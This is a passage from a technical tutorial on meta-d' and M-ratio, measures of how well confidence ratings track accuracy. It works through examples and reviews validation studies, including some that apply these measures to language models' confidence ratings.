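The type 2 rates follow from areas under the two normal curves. After a "true" verdict they are

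type 2 hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c_T) / Φ(d'/2 − c)

type 2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c_T) / Φ(−d'/2 − c)

and after a "false" verdict they are

type 2 hit rate = Φ(d'/2 + c_F) / Φ(d'/2 + c)

type 2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 + c_F) / Φ(−d'/2 + c)

In the first formula, the numerator is the share of true statements that the judge calls "true" with high confidence, and the denominator is the share the judge calls "true" at any confidence level. The ratio is therefore the proportion of correct "true" verdicts that the judge gives with high confidence.

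With d' and c fixed, moving c_T traces one curve for "true" verdicts, and moving c_F traces another for "false" verdicts. An ideal judge can choose a point on each curve by being more or less willing to report high confidence, but can't get above either curve. If a real judge's points fall below the curves, their confidence is less informative than an ideal judge's would be with the same d' and c.

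### Judge A's meta-d' by hand

After either kind of verdict, A's type 2 hit rate is 0.571 and type 2 false-alarm rate is 0.40. Because A's criterion, c, is also 0, the same calculation applies to both verdicts.

An ideal judge with A's d' of 1.05 also, like A, gives high confidence to 40% of wrong verdicts. This judge answers "true" to 30% of false statements, so it must answer a confident "true" to 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%, of them. The top 12% of a normal curve starts 1.175 standard deviations above the mean. False statements average −0.524, so c_T is 0.65. About 45% of true statements exceed c_T and 70% exceed c, which gives a type 2 hit rate of 0.45/0.70, or 0.64.

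Judge A was confident in 40 of the 70 correct verdicts, a rate of 0.571. An ideal judge who was confident in 12 of the 30 errors would have been confident in about 45 of the correct verdicts.

To find meta-d', keep A's two type 2 rates and try lower values of d'. At each value, one can work out where c_T would have to be to produce the hit rate, and where it would have to be to produce the false-alarm rate. The right value is the one at which a single c_T does both:

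| Trial value | c_T needed for a type 2 hit rate of 0.571 | c_T needed for a type 2 false-alarm rate of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

A's meta-d' is therefore about 0.72.

If A had been confident in 45 of the right verdicts instead of 40, meta-d' would have been 1.05, equal to d', instead of 0.72. With 35, it would have been about 0.42. The standard error of A's meta-d' is roughly 0.45, compared with 0.26 for A's d', because the comparison of right and wrong verdicts depends heavily on the 30 wrong ones. A's true meta-d' could plausibly be anywhere from zero to well above 1.05.

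### Fitting by maximum likelihood

A confidence scale with more than two levels gives several points on each type 2 curve. Usually no value of meta-d' fits all of them exactly, so researchers need a rule for choosing the best fit. Maniscalco and Lau use maximum likelihood, meaning they find the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable.

The data are counts of judgments, sorted by whether the statement was true, what the verdict was and how confident the judge was. The standard software takes them as two lists, each ordered from the most confident "false" verdict to the most confident "true" verdict. A's lists are 20, 15, 9, 6 for false statements and 6, 9, 15, 20 for true ones.

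For each cell, the model gives a probability. The criteria divide the scale of impressions into regions, one for each combination of verdict and confidence level. The probability of a confidence level, given the statement and the verdict, is the area of the curve in that region divided by the total area on the same side of c. Multiplying over all the ratings gives the likelihood:

L = Π P(y | s, r)^n(y, s, r)

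Here y is the confidence level, s is the type of statement, r is the verdict and n is the number of ratings for each combination of the three. A computer searches for the meta-d' and confidence criteria that maximize L or, more conveniently, its logarithm.

Every probability in the product is conditional on the judge's verdict. The fit therefore depends on how confidence was distributed within the right verdicts and within the wrong ones, not on how often the judge was right. Meta-d' can be lower than, equal to or higher than d'.

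The table below gives the likelihood of A's ratings at four values of meta-d', relative to the likelihood at the best-fitting value. Each row uses the confidence criteria, symmetrical around 0, that make A's ratings most likely for that meta-d'.

| Meta-d' | Confidence criteria | Predicted type 2 hit rate | Predicted type 2 false-alarm rate | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
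| 0.72 | ±0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | ±0.73 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 2.00 | ±0.83 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

If A used the evidence perfectly, A's ratings would be about three-quarters as probable as they are at the best-fitting meta-d', so the ratings are hardly evidence that A's confidence is worse than ideal. They are also not strong evidence that A's confidence carries any information, but they rule out a meta-d' as high as 2.

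### The constraint on the criterion

The type 2 curves depend on c as well as d', so the model must include its own criterion, meta-c. If meta-c could vary freely in the fit, the fitted model might describe a judge with quite a different leaning towards "true" or "false". Maniscalco and Lau therefore hold the bias constant, but constant bias can be defined in several ways when d' changes.

Suppose a judge has a d' of 3 and a c of 1. True statements average 1.5, so the criterion is somewhat below their average. If meta-d' is 1, the average for true statements falls to 0.5, and keeping c at 1 would put the criterion above it. Keeping the likelihood ratio at the criterion constant would be worse, because it would move the criterion to 3, where an ideal judge would accept fewer than 1% of true statements.

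Maniscalco and Lau instead keep the relative criterion, c' = c/d', which is 1/3 in this example. The criterion then moves to 0.33 and stays in much the same position relative to the two averages. In general,

meta-c = meta-d' × c/d'

For judge A, c is 0, so meta-c is 0 for any meta-d'. Judge B has a c of −0.95 and a d' of 1.60, so c' is −0.59. If B's meta-d' were 0.80, meta-c would be −0.48. The rule works poorly for a judge who can barely tell truths from lies, because dividing c by a d' close to zero gives a very large number that changes greatly with small errors in d'.

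The criteria must also be in order, with those for higher confidence further from c. A four-level confidence scale needs seven criteria: three for confidence in "false" verdicts, one for the verdict itself and three for confidence in "true" verdicts. They divide the scale of impressions into eight regions. The search rejects any solution with two criteria out of order, since it would describe a judge who needed stronger evidence for a rating of 2 than for a rating of 3.

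### Empty cells

A four-level confidence scale produces 16 counts, eight of them for wrong verdicts. A made only 30 errors, so on this scale some of those eight counts could easily be zero. Zeros can interfere with the estimate the same way perfect scores interfere with d'.

The usual remedy is to add a small amount to every cell. Software documentation from the Embodied Computation Group suggests adding 1 divided by the number of possible responses to each type of statement, which is 1/4 for two confidence levels and 1/8 for four. These amounts add up to 0.5 across the confidence levels of each verdict, so the method extends the log-linear correction for d' to confidence ratings.

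The added amounts can determine the result when the judge's ratings contain little information. In the earlier example, Judge B was confident in every "false" and in no "true", so every value of meta-d' fits B's ratings perfectly. Adding 0.25 to each cell gives B's "false" verdicts a type 2 hit rate of 0.99 and a type 2 false-alarm rate of 0.90. The difference between these rates comes entirely from the correction and from B having made only two wrong "false" verdicts, even though it looks like a little insight into which "false" verdicts are wrong.

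### Least squares, and why to assume equal variances

Maniscalco and Lau also provide a program that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed type 2 rates. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco describes its algorithm as cruder and slower than the likelihood version, although it doesn't require optimization software. An R version, *fit_meta_d_SSE*, searches a grid of meta-d' values in steps of 0.01 and by default adds a constant to every cell. The two methods agree for A, whose rates a single meta-d' can reproduce exactly. But the likelihood method gives more weight to rates based on more verdicts, while plain least squares gives a rate based on 15 verdicts the same weight as one based on 35.

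Both methods let the researcher specify how variable the evidence is for false statements relative to true ones. An earlier version of the authors' program estimated this ratio from the confidence ratings and then used it to find meta-d' from the same ratings. They no longer recommend this, and Maniscalco advises setting the ratio to 1 unless the researcher has measured it independently by changing the base rate or the payoffs.

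The reason is that unequal variances and uneven insight are hard to tell apart. In one simulation, Maniscalco and Lau generated ten million responses from a judge who used the evidence fully, but for whom one type of stimulus was 0.7 times as variable as the other. Under the equal-variance model, d' was 1.7, but meta-d' was 1.05 after one response and 2.40 after the other. Assuming equal variances doesn't remove this false appearance of uneven insight, but it does avoid the circularity of using the ratings to help set the standard by which they are judged.

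Two-alternative tasks such as debates can avoid the problem because each pair contains one true statement and one false one. Even if true statements are more variable than false ones, pairs with the true statement first are about as variable as pairs with it second. The researcher treats "the first one is true" as the "true" verdict and fits the model as before. The factor of √2 that separates two-alternative scores from yes/no scores applies to both d' and meta-d', so it cancels in their ratio.

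### The ratio and the difference

An able judge will usually have a higher meta-d' than a weak one. To find out how well judges use the evidence they have, researchers compare meta-d' with d' in one of two ways:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

M-difference = meta-d' − d'

A's M-ratio is 0.72/1.05, or 0.69, and A's M-difference is −0.33. An ideal judge has an M-ratio of 1 and an M-difference of 0. For judges who fit the model, these measures correct for how hard the test is. Two ideal judges with d' values of 2 and 1 had gammas of 0.79 and 0.49, but both have an M-ratio of 1.

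The ratio and the difference can rank judges differently. A judge with a d' of 3 and a meta-d' of 2.5 has a difference of −0.5, a larger shortfall than A's, but a better M-ratio, at 0.83. The ratio is easier to interpret because it can be read as a proportion of the available evidence, but it becomes erratic when d' is close to zero. If A's meta-d' stayed at 0.72 and A's d' were 0.2, about the average for lie detection, the M-ratio would be 3.6.

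An M-ratio above 1 is possible. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, gives several reasons why confidence might be more informative than the verdicts, such as hunches, further thought after the response, or knowledge of something else that affects performance. Someone judging a statement might answer "true", then notice a contradiction and report low confidence. The contradiction would make the confidence rating more informative without changing the verdict.

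Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Two judges could both have a meta-d' of 1 while one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2. Their ratings would separate right verdicts from wrong ones equally well, in the sense Maniscalco and Lau call absolute sensitivity. A psychologist studying self-knowledge would care that the judge with the d' of 1 does better relative to ability. An editor choosing between the two should prefer the judge with the d' of 2, whose verdicts are more often right and whose confidence is no less useful.

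### What meta-d' leaves out

Meta-d' does not measure how confident a judge is. When the ideal judge demanded more and more evidence before reporting high confidence, this raised gamma from 0.73 to 0.93, but meta-d' stayed at 2.

Meta-d' also does not measure calibration, because the fit uses only the order of the confidence levels. Relabelling the levels without reordering them changes nothing. A's meta-d' stayed at 0.72 when new labels corrected A's calibration, and it would still be 0.72 if A used "high" for 99% and "low" for 98%.

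Meta-d' also can't show why a judge's score is low. Maniscalco and Lau call the measure descriptive rather than explanatory. They simulated a judge with a d' of 2 whose confidence was based on a noisier copy of the impression behind the verdict. With added noise of one standard deviation, meta-d' fell to 1.07. But other kinds of loss, such as forgetting part of the evidence before rating confidence, would produce similar values.

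Different kinds of skill can also produce similar M-ratios. The judge whose confidence only separated easy statements from hard ones has an overall d' of about 1.45, a meta-d' of about 0.88 and an M-ratio of 0.60, which is close to A's.

### Separate values for "true" and "false" verdicts

Using a single meta-d' means assuming that the judge's confidence is equally informative after both kinds of verdict, which may not be true. A reader who finds a false date in a statement has a specific reason to be sure the statement is false, but a reader who finds no error may just have missed one.

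Maniscalco and Lau therefore introduced response-specific meta-d'. The researcher fits the same model twice, once to the ratings after "true" verdicts and once to the ratings after "false" verdicts, with the same c' in both.

A's two values are both 0.72, because A's ratings follow the same pattern on both sides. But suppose A had distributed the 52 high-confidence ratings differently:

| Verdict | Right, high confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Type 2 hit rate | Type 2 false-alarm rate | Response-specific meta-d' |
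|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 24 of 35 | 5 of 15 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| "False" | 16 of 35 | 7 of 15 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.04 |

A's overall type 2 rates would still be 0.57 and 0.40, but A's confidence would be useful only after a "true" verdict. An editor who asked A to flag false claims could ignore how sure A was about each flag. But each of these values is based on only 50 verdicts, 15 of them wrong, and has a standard error of at least 0.6. Showing that the two values really differ would take far more data than A's.

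### Fleming's hierarchical estimate

Most studies compare groups of people who each give a limited number of ratings. The original procedure fits meta-d' to each person separately, and the researcher then enters the results into an ordinary statistical test. That test treats every person's value as equally reliable, even though some people made too few errors to give a useful estimate. In 2017, Fleming published HMeta-d, a method that estimates everyone's values together.

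Each person j has an M-ratio, M_j, and the logarithms of these ratios follow a normal distribution across the group:

log(M_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

meta-d'_j = M_j × d'_j

The researcher mainly wants μ, which describes the typical person in the group. Using logarithms gives M-ratios of 0.5 and 2 equal weight, since they are half and double the ideal. It also keeps M_j positive, so the model can't describe someone with a positive d' who is more confident when wrong than when right.

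The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it using the ratings. The prior for μ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to M-ratios from about 0.14 to 7, centred on the ideal value of 1. Fleming chose it to cover estimates from 167 people in his laboratory's studies of perception. The computer draws thousands of samples from the updated distribution, and the middle 95% give an interval for μ. As in the mixed model for lie detection, individual estimates shrink towards the group average, and empty cells need no correction.

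Fleming illustrated the method with 7 patients who had damage to the front of the brain and 19 healthy people. Participants judged which of two patches contained more dots, then rated their confidence. The patients had a lower M-ratio than the healthy group, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The interval for the patients' M-ratio was wider than the healthy group's, as expected with only seven patients.

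The evidence for the new hierarchical method comes mainly from simulations. Fleming simulated groups of 20 people with a known M-ratio of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and gave each person between 20 and 400 trials. In one set of simulations, d' was 0.5, 1 or 2. In another, d' stayed at 1 while the confidence criteria varied. He repeated each combination 100 times and compared the hierarchical estimates with those from maximum likelihood and least squares.

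When d' and the criteria were moderate, all three methods recovered the true M-ratio of 1. When d' was low and each person had fewer than about 100 trials, the two older methods severely underestimated the M-ratio. When d' was high, they overestimated it. These errors went in the same direction across the group, so testing more people would not have averaged them out. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, a test often rejected the true M-ratio, though the hierarchical method kept these false positives under control down to about 50 trials. With 20 trials and a high d', all three methods overestimated the M-ratio.

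Sessions of 16 or 40 items are common in research on judging statements. With so few items, the older methods could wrongly make a group of weak judges appear to lack insight. The hierarchical method reduces that risk, but Fleming's simulations did not cover a d' as low as the 0.2 typical of lie detection. By default, the method also treats each person's d' as known exactly. For A, this would ignore a standard error of 0.26 in d', the denominator of the M-ratio, although the program can optionally estimate d' and meta-d' together.

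Researchers can extend the model, for example to estimate the correlation between M-ratios on two tasks. r-universe's *Fit the Meta-D' Model of Confidence Ratings Using 'brms'* (2026) describes a package that estimates meta-d' within a regression in brms, the software Vuorre and Zloteanu used to fit their model of judges and clips.

### A study of contested science

Said, Fischer and Anders (2021), in *Contested science*, applied meta-d' to people reading evidence on disputed subjects, a task closer to judging claims than detecting dots or tones is. They asked whether people who know when they have misread evidence are less likely to become more extreme in their beliefs.

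They recruited 354 people online and gave them research summaries of about 100 words each. Four were about climate change, two supporting the view that humans cause it and two rejecting it. Eight were about nanotechnology, half emphasizing its benefits and half its risks. After each summary, participants judged from memory which way the evidence pointed and rated their certainty in that judgment from 50% to 100%. They also gave their own opinion on each topic before and after reading.

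In this design, the type 1 task is to say which side a text supports, not whether the text is right. For climate change, average d' was 1.52 and average meta-d' was 1.07. For nanotechnology, they were 1.64 and 1.40. Said and colleagues then split participants into those above and below the average meta-d' and counted how many ended with a more extreme version of their original opinion.

| | Below-average meta-d' | Above-average meta-d' |
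|---|---|---|
| Became more extreme on climate change | 17.9% of 195 | 4.4% of 159 |
| Became more extreme on nanotechnology | 9.6% of 198 | 7.7% of 156 |

The fourfold difference for climate change comes from about 35 people in one group and 7 in the other. The gap of 13.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3 by the usual formula for two proportions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The small gap for nanotechnology was not significant. Participants with low meta-d' were also more influenced by their prior opinions when reading. On texts that supported human causes of climate change, each additional point of prior belief shifted their reading by 0.30 points, compared with 0.07 for those with high meta-d'.

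It is less clear that meta-d' measured insight here. Said and colleagues acknowledge that so few texts give imprecise estimates, which is why they used Fleming's hierarchical method. But the smallest test in Fleming's simulations had 20 trials per person, while this study had four for climate change and eight for nanotechnology. Fleming also advises against using individual estimates from the hierarchical model in ordinary statistical tests, because each estimate depends on the rest of the group.

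The climate texts were also too easy. The highest d' in the data was 1.93, which is what the log-linear correction gives someone who reads all four texts correctly. The next possible score is 0.97, so the 261 participants with an above-average d' must all have made no mistakes. They therefore had no wrong readings for their confidence to distinguish from right ones. Only 159 people had an above-average meta-d', so at least 102 of these perfect readers were in the low meta-d' group. They can only have differed from the perfect readers in the high group in how they used the confidence scale on four correct answers. The split may therefore have sorted people partly by how confident they were, which meta-d' is supposed to exclude.

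Ability could also explain some of the result. People with a below-average d' were also more likely to become more extreme about climate change (19.4% compared with 9.2%), and d' correlated with meta-d' at 0.41. Said and colleagues used meta-d' rather than the M-ratio and divided participants by d' and by meta-d' in separate analyses, so their comparison doesn't show whether knowing when one has misread a text matters beyond reading it correctly. A test with more texts, hard enough for everyone to misread some, could separate the two.

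## 2013 to 2026: Tests of meta-d' and its rivals

Maniscalco and Lau meant the ratio of meta-d' to d' to be unaffected by how hard the task is, how far the judge leans towards one verdict and how readily the judge reports high confidence. For an ideal judge, the ratio has these properties by construction. The question is how far it keeps them for real judges, whose confidence departs from the model.

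Barrett, Dienes and Seth studied this in 2013 with mathematical analysis and simulations. They modelled judges whose confidence came from a degraded or improved copy of the evidence behind their verdicts. Meta-d' usually rose and fell with the quality of the copy and changed little when they moved the judge's criteria, but it became unstable in extreme cases. Judge B's record shows how a strong bias can cause such instability. B gave only two wrong "false" verdicts, so changing the confidence rating on one of them moves B's type 2 false-alarm rate after "false" by 0.5.

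Simulations show how a measure will behave with real people only if those people resemble the simulated judge. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, therefore used data from real people.

### Seventeen measures on six datasets

Rahnev used six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. After exclusions, they contained 1,072 people and more than half a million trials. People made two-choice visual judgments, such as whether a display held more X's or O's, which way a striped patch tilted, or which of two squares contained more dots.

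The 17 measures include meta-d', M-ratio, M-difference and four older statistics: the area under the type 2 ROC curve, gamma, phi, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong verdicts. Rahnev also corrected each of the four for ability by comparing the observed value with the one signal detection theory predicts from the person's d' and criteria. For example, Judge A's gamma is 0.33, while an ideal judge with A's d' and similar confidence criteria would have 0.47. The corrected value is 0.33/0.47, or 0.71, close to A's M-ratio of 0.69. The last two measures come from models of how confidence goes wrong.

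To test validity, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings in 2%, 4% or 6% of trials, lowering them by one point on some right answers and raising them by one point on some wrong ones. A valid measure should fall, and all 17 measures did. In the largest dataset, average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72, respectively. Judge A's meta-d' is about as sensitive. It would have dropped from 0.72 to 0.52 if A had reported low instead of high confidence in one right verdict, and high instead of low confidence in one wrong verdict.

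This is a lenient test of validity because it shows that a measure responds to the link between confidence and accuracy, but not whether other factors also affect the measure.

Precision was the size of the fall divided by the measure's ordinary variation between batches of trials. When 2% of ratings were altered, the average fall was 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 trials, 0.50 in batches of 100 and 1.04 in batches of 400. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, which suggests that the data limit precision more than the choice of formula does.

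### Difficulty, verdict bias and confidence bias

The table gives Rahnev's results for seven of the measures. The effects of easier tasks and of higher ratings are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and values near zero are best. The verdict bias column gives each measure's correlation with the size of the bias, regardless of its direction. In the two reliability columns, values near 1 are best.

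| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher ratings | Correlation with verdict bias | Split-half reliability, 100 trials | Test-retest reliability, 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| M-difference | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
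| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

Rahnev tested the effect of difficulty by comparing the easiest and hardest trials within three datasets. Meta-d' rose steeply on easier trials, as it should, because an ideal judge's meta-d' equals d'. Dividing meta-d' by d' to get M-ratio removed nearly all of this effect. M-ratio was slightly lower on easier trials in all three datasets, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Subtracting d' to get M-difference worked less well. M-difference was clearly lower on easier trials in every dataset, so it is a poor way to compare judges who faced tests of different difficulty.

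Confidence bias matters because many things change people's confidence without changing their accuracy. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 such findings about perception in the past 15 years. For example, when people judge which of two overlaid patterns is stronger, they are more confident if both have high contrast than if both are faint, even when they are right equally often. In memory research, people expect to remember words better when the type is larger, although type size makes practically no difference to how well they remember them.

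To see whether such shifts affect the measures, Rahnev shortened each confidence scale by one point in two ways. On a four-point scale, merging 1 with 2 and renumbering the rest gives lower ratings overall than merging 3 with 4. The verdicts and the order of the ratings are the same in both versions, and meta-d' should also be the same for a judge who fits the model. In the real data, the version with higher ratings gave a higher meta-d' and, to a lesser extent, a higher M-ratio. Two judges with equal insight could therefore get somewhat different M-ratios because one reports higher confidence.

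There is less evidence on verdict bias. In the only suitable dataset, ten people judged the tilt of a pattern under seven combinations of payoffs and base rates. Their criteria shifted a lot, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly. A moderate effect is still possible, because the sample was small and participants rated their confidence on a two-point scale.

### The same judge on another day

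Split-half reliability is the correlation between people's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Across the measures, it averaged 0.42 with 50 trials in each half and 0.86 with 100. Test-retest reliability compares scores from different days, and M-ratio's was low. Among 70 people tested on six days, it was 0.16 with 50 trials a day, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400. At 0.23, someone who scored 0.30 above the average M-ratio on one day should expect to score only about 0.07 above it on another.

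The split-half figures are hard to trust. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling a test's length should raise a correlation of 0.42 to about 0.60, not 0.86. If M-ratio really had so little noise at 100 trials, using 400 should barely have improved its agreement between days, yet that agreement nearly doubled. Swings in insight lasting a few minutes could explain some of this, because they would affect odd and even trials alike. The test-retest figures are the safer guide to whether a score describes a person or only a session, although they come from a single dataset.

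Meta-d' was more stable from day to day, with a reliability of 0.71 at 400 trials, but much of that stability may come from d', whose reliability was 0.84. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within the same people, and ideally 400 for comparing different people. Judge A's 100 statements meet only the first recommendation.

Rahnev concludes that M-ratio is still a good default because none of the other measures is clearly better. But he warns against assuming that a value below 1 means evidence was lost between the verdict and the confidence rating, or that a value above 1 means evidence was gained.

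### When d' is close to zero

M-ratio has a weakness that more careful ratings cannot fix, because the weakness comes from its denominator, d'. Suppose a judge sees 50 true and 50 false statements and accepts 31 of the true ones and 26 of the false ones, which is about average accuracy for lie detection. In the table, meta-d' stays at 0.25 and only a few verdicts change.

| Hits out of 50 | False alarms out of 50 | d' | M-ratio if meta-d' is 0.25 |
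|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 24 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 31 | 26 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 29 | 27 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 27 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 28 | −0.05 | −4.9 |

Changing six verdicts is enough to turn a judge who appears ideal into one with a large negative M-ratio. Changes of this size commonly happen by chance. The standard error of d' is about 0.25 here, so a judge whose true d' is 0.26 would score zero or below about one time in six. For Judge A, two more or two fewer hits would only shift M-ratio to between 0.62 and 0.77.

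The numerator is uncertain too, since this judge's meta-d' would have a standard error of about 0.4 with two confidence levels and 100 statements. M-difference avoids the division, but its standard error would be about 0.5, twice the judge's d'. The average lie detector has a d' of 0.23, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of that would take about 12,000 statements.

Rahnev advises using M-ratio where d' is above 1 (accuracy above roughly 69%), and Judge A is only just above that threshold. He also excluded anyone who was right less than 60% of the time, so the average person judging lies, who is right 54% of the time, would have been left out of his data. If performance has to be low, he suggests checking any result with both a difference measure and an uncorrected one, because changes in difficulty bias them in opposite directions.

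### False positives and pooled trials

A good measure should also rarely find a difference between groups that do not differ. At the usual threshold, 5% of such comparisons should be significant by chance. To test this, researchers resampled 46 datasets from the Confidence Database into 5,000 artificial experiments, each with two groups drawn from the same people.

Meta-d', gamma and the area under the type 2 ROC curve produced false positives at about the expected rate. An ordinary t-test on M-ratio produced too few, which means it will also miss real differences. This happens because a few extreme ratios inflate the apparent spread within each group and obscure the difference between groups. Taking logarithms of the ratios, or comparing their ranks, solved the problem.

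Fleming's hierarchical method gave slightly too many false positives when the researcher fitted each group separately. Separate fitting shrinks every estimate towards its own group's average, which makes the two groups look more distinct than they are. Fitting both groups in one model, with a prior on the difference between them, brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. In tests of whether M-ratio varied with a continuous trait, the method's default priors made it too conservative.

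Pooling everyone's trials did far more damage. One common analysis fits a single logistic regression to all the trials, using the confidence rating to predict whether a verdict is right. Some versions let people differ in accuracy but assume that everyone's confidence is equally informative. If one group happens to contain a few people with better insight, such a regression treats each of their hundreds of ratings as independent evidence about the whole group. The false-positive rate was far too high, and it rose with the number of trials per person. It fell to about 5% once the regression let the link between confidence and accuracy vary between people. Leaving clip effects out of a lie-detection model causes a similar error, in which adding more judges makes a chance result look certain.

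Researchers who try several measures and report whichever one gives a significant result also raise their risk of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive was about 8% with two measures chosen at random and about 17% with nine. Choosing the measure before seeing the data avoids the problem.

Pooling statements of different difficulty distorts M-ratio even for a single judge. Suppose a judge has a d' of 3 on half the statements and 0 on the other half, uses all the evidence when rating confidence, and has confidence criteria at −1 and +1. Analysed together, the statements give a d' of 1.15 and a meta-d' of about 1.27, so M-ratio is 1.11. This suggests that the judge had more information when rating confidence than when giving the verdict, although both came from the same impression. Rahnev therefore recommends using a single level of difficulty, though that is hard to arrange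 with factual claims.

### What the rivals assume

The area under the type 2 ROC curve needs no theory of how evidence varies and works with a continuous confidence scale, but it mixes insight with ability. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, showed how this can mislead. They gave three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, three tasks: deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model answered at least 10,000 items per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

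Across the nine combinations of model and task, the area correlated with d' at 0.9. GPT-5's M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but its area did. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task, but a smaller area, in line with its lower d'. Someone deciding which answers to double-check may still prefer the area, because it measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones on that task. But it is the wrong measure for comparing how efficiently the models' ratings use the information behind their answers.

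Process models specify how errors in confidence arise. In the meta-noise model, the evidence needed for high confidence varies from one verdict to the next. The variation follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps the confidence criterion from crossing to the wrong side of the verdict criterion. The meta-uncertainty model assumes that people don't know exactly how noisy their own impressions are, so they misjudge how reliable a given impression is.

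Both models can combine several levels of difficulty into one score, provided the researcher knows which items belong to which level. But neither can describe a judge who notices something new after giving the verdict, because neither model's noise can be negative. Meta-uncertainty was also the least precise of the 17 measures in Rahnev's tests. More worryingly, people's scores on the two models were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in three datasets. If both measured a general ability to judge one's own accuracy, the scores should correlate far more strongly.

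Meta-d' implies a process model, although few researchers who use it say so. Its formula for each rating divides one area of the bell curve by the whole area on the same side of the criterion. This would be correct for someone who gave a verdict, then drew a fresh impression from the same side of the criterion and based their confidence on that. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared this model with ten others on 13 experiments, and at least one alternative fitted better in every experiment. For several visual tasks, the best models let confidence depend partly on how clearly the person saw the stimulus, whichever answer it favoured. Other models fitted best when people compared line lengths or numbers of dots.

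Rausch concludes that the field's reliance on M-ratio is misplaced. His result undermines the reading of M-ratio as the exact share of evidence that reaches confidence, but it doesn't show how far M-ratio would mislead someone who only wants to rank judges. Rahnev's tests, which don't require the model to be true, are more reassuring on that question. Both used perceptual tasks, so neither establishes how people form confidence in a verdict about an argument.

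Meta-I, a measure from information theory, requires no process model. It measures, in bits, how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether a verdict is right. Judge A is right 70% of the time, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty per verdict. Knowing whether A's confidence was high or low reduces the average to 0.863 bits, so A's ratings provide 0.018 bits of information. The ratings of an ideal judge with A's d' and similar confidence criteria would provide about 0.037 bits. A's ratings therefore provide about half the ideal information, although A's M-ratio is 0.69. The two figures are consistent because, at these low levels, information grows roughly with the square of sensitivity, and 0.69² is 0.48.

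Measuring in bits requires no assumptions about bell curves and can extend to tasks with more than two answers. But meta-I still depends on ability, so researchers have proposed relative versions, such as RMI, to correct for this. Meta-I is also biased upward in small samples. With two meaningless confidence levels, it would come to about 0.007 bits over 100 verdicts by chance, more than a third of A's total. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen propose to apply Rahnev's tests to these measures, which would show whether they are more reliable than M-ratio in practice.

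Software is no longer much of an obstacle to such comparisons. *METASIGNAL* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Python package that computes all 17 of Rahnev's measures for two-choice tasks and includes experimental code for the information-theoretic ones. Earlier tools offered fewer measures. The original MATLAB code and its Python port compute standard meta-d', metadpy and HMeta-d add Bayesian versions, and the R package statConfR fits confidence models and computes measures in bits.

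Ranjan and colleagues reproduced Rahnev's main results, but the two programs' estimates of meta-d' differed by up to 0.14 for individual participants because the programs search for the best fit differently. That is about as much as the average meta-d' fell when Rahnev corrupted 2% of the ratings. They also found that the information-theoretic ratios become unstable at low sensitivity, so these ratios are also unreliable for the average lie detector, whose sensitivity is low.

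### The confidence scale

Meta-d' uses only the order of the ratings, but the choice of scale still matters. Whether judges rate from 1 to 4 or from 0 to 100 affects how finely they divide their confidence and which numbers they favour. With a 0–100 scale, researchers must also choose how to group the ratings into a few levels before fitting meta-d'. Nobody yet knows how much information different groupings lose.

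Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and varied only the range of the confidence scale. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

Every model's reported M-ratio was higher on a 0–20 scale, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Among scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, every model's meta-d' was lowest on the 0–5 scale. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69 when the range was 60–100.

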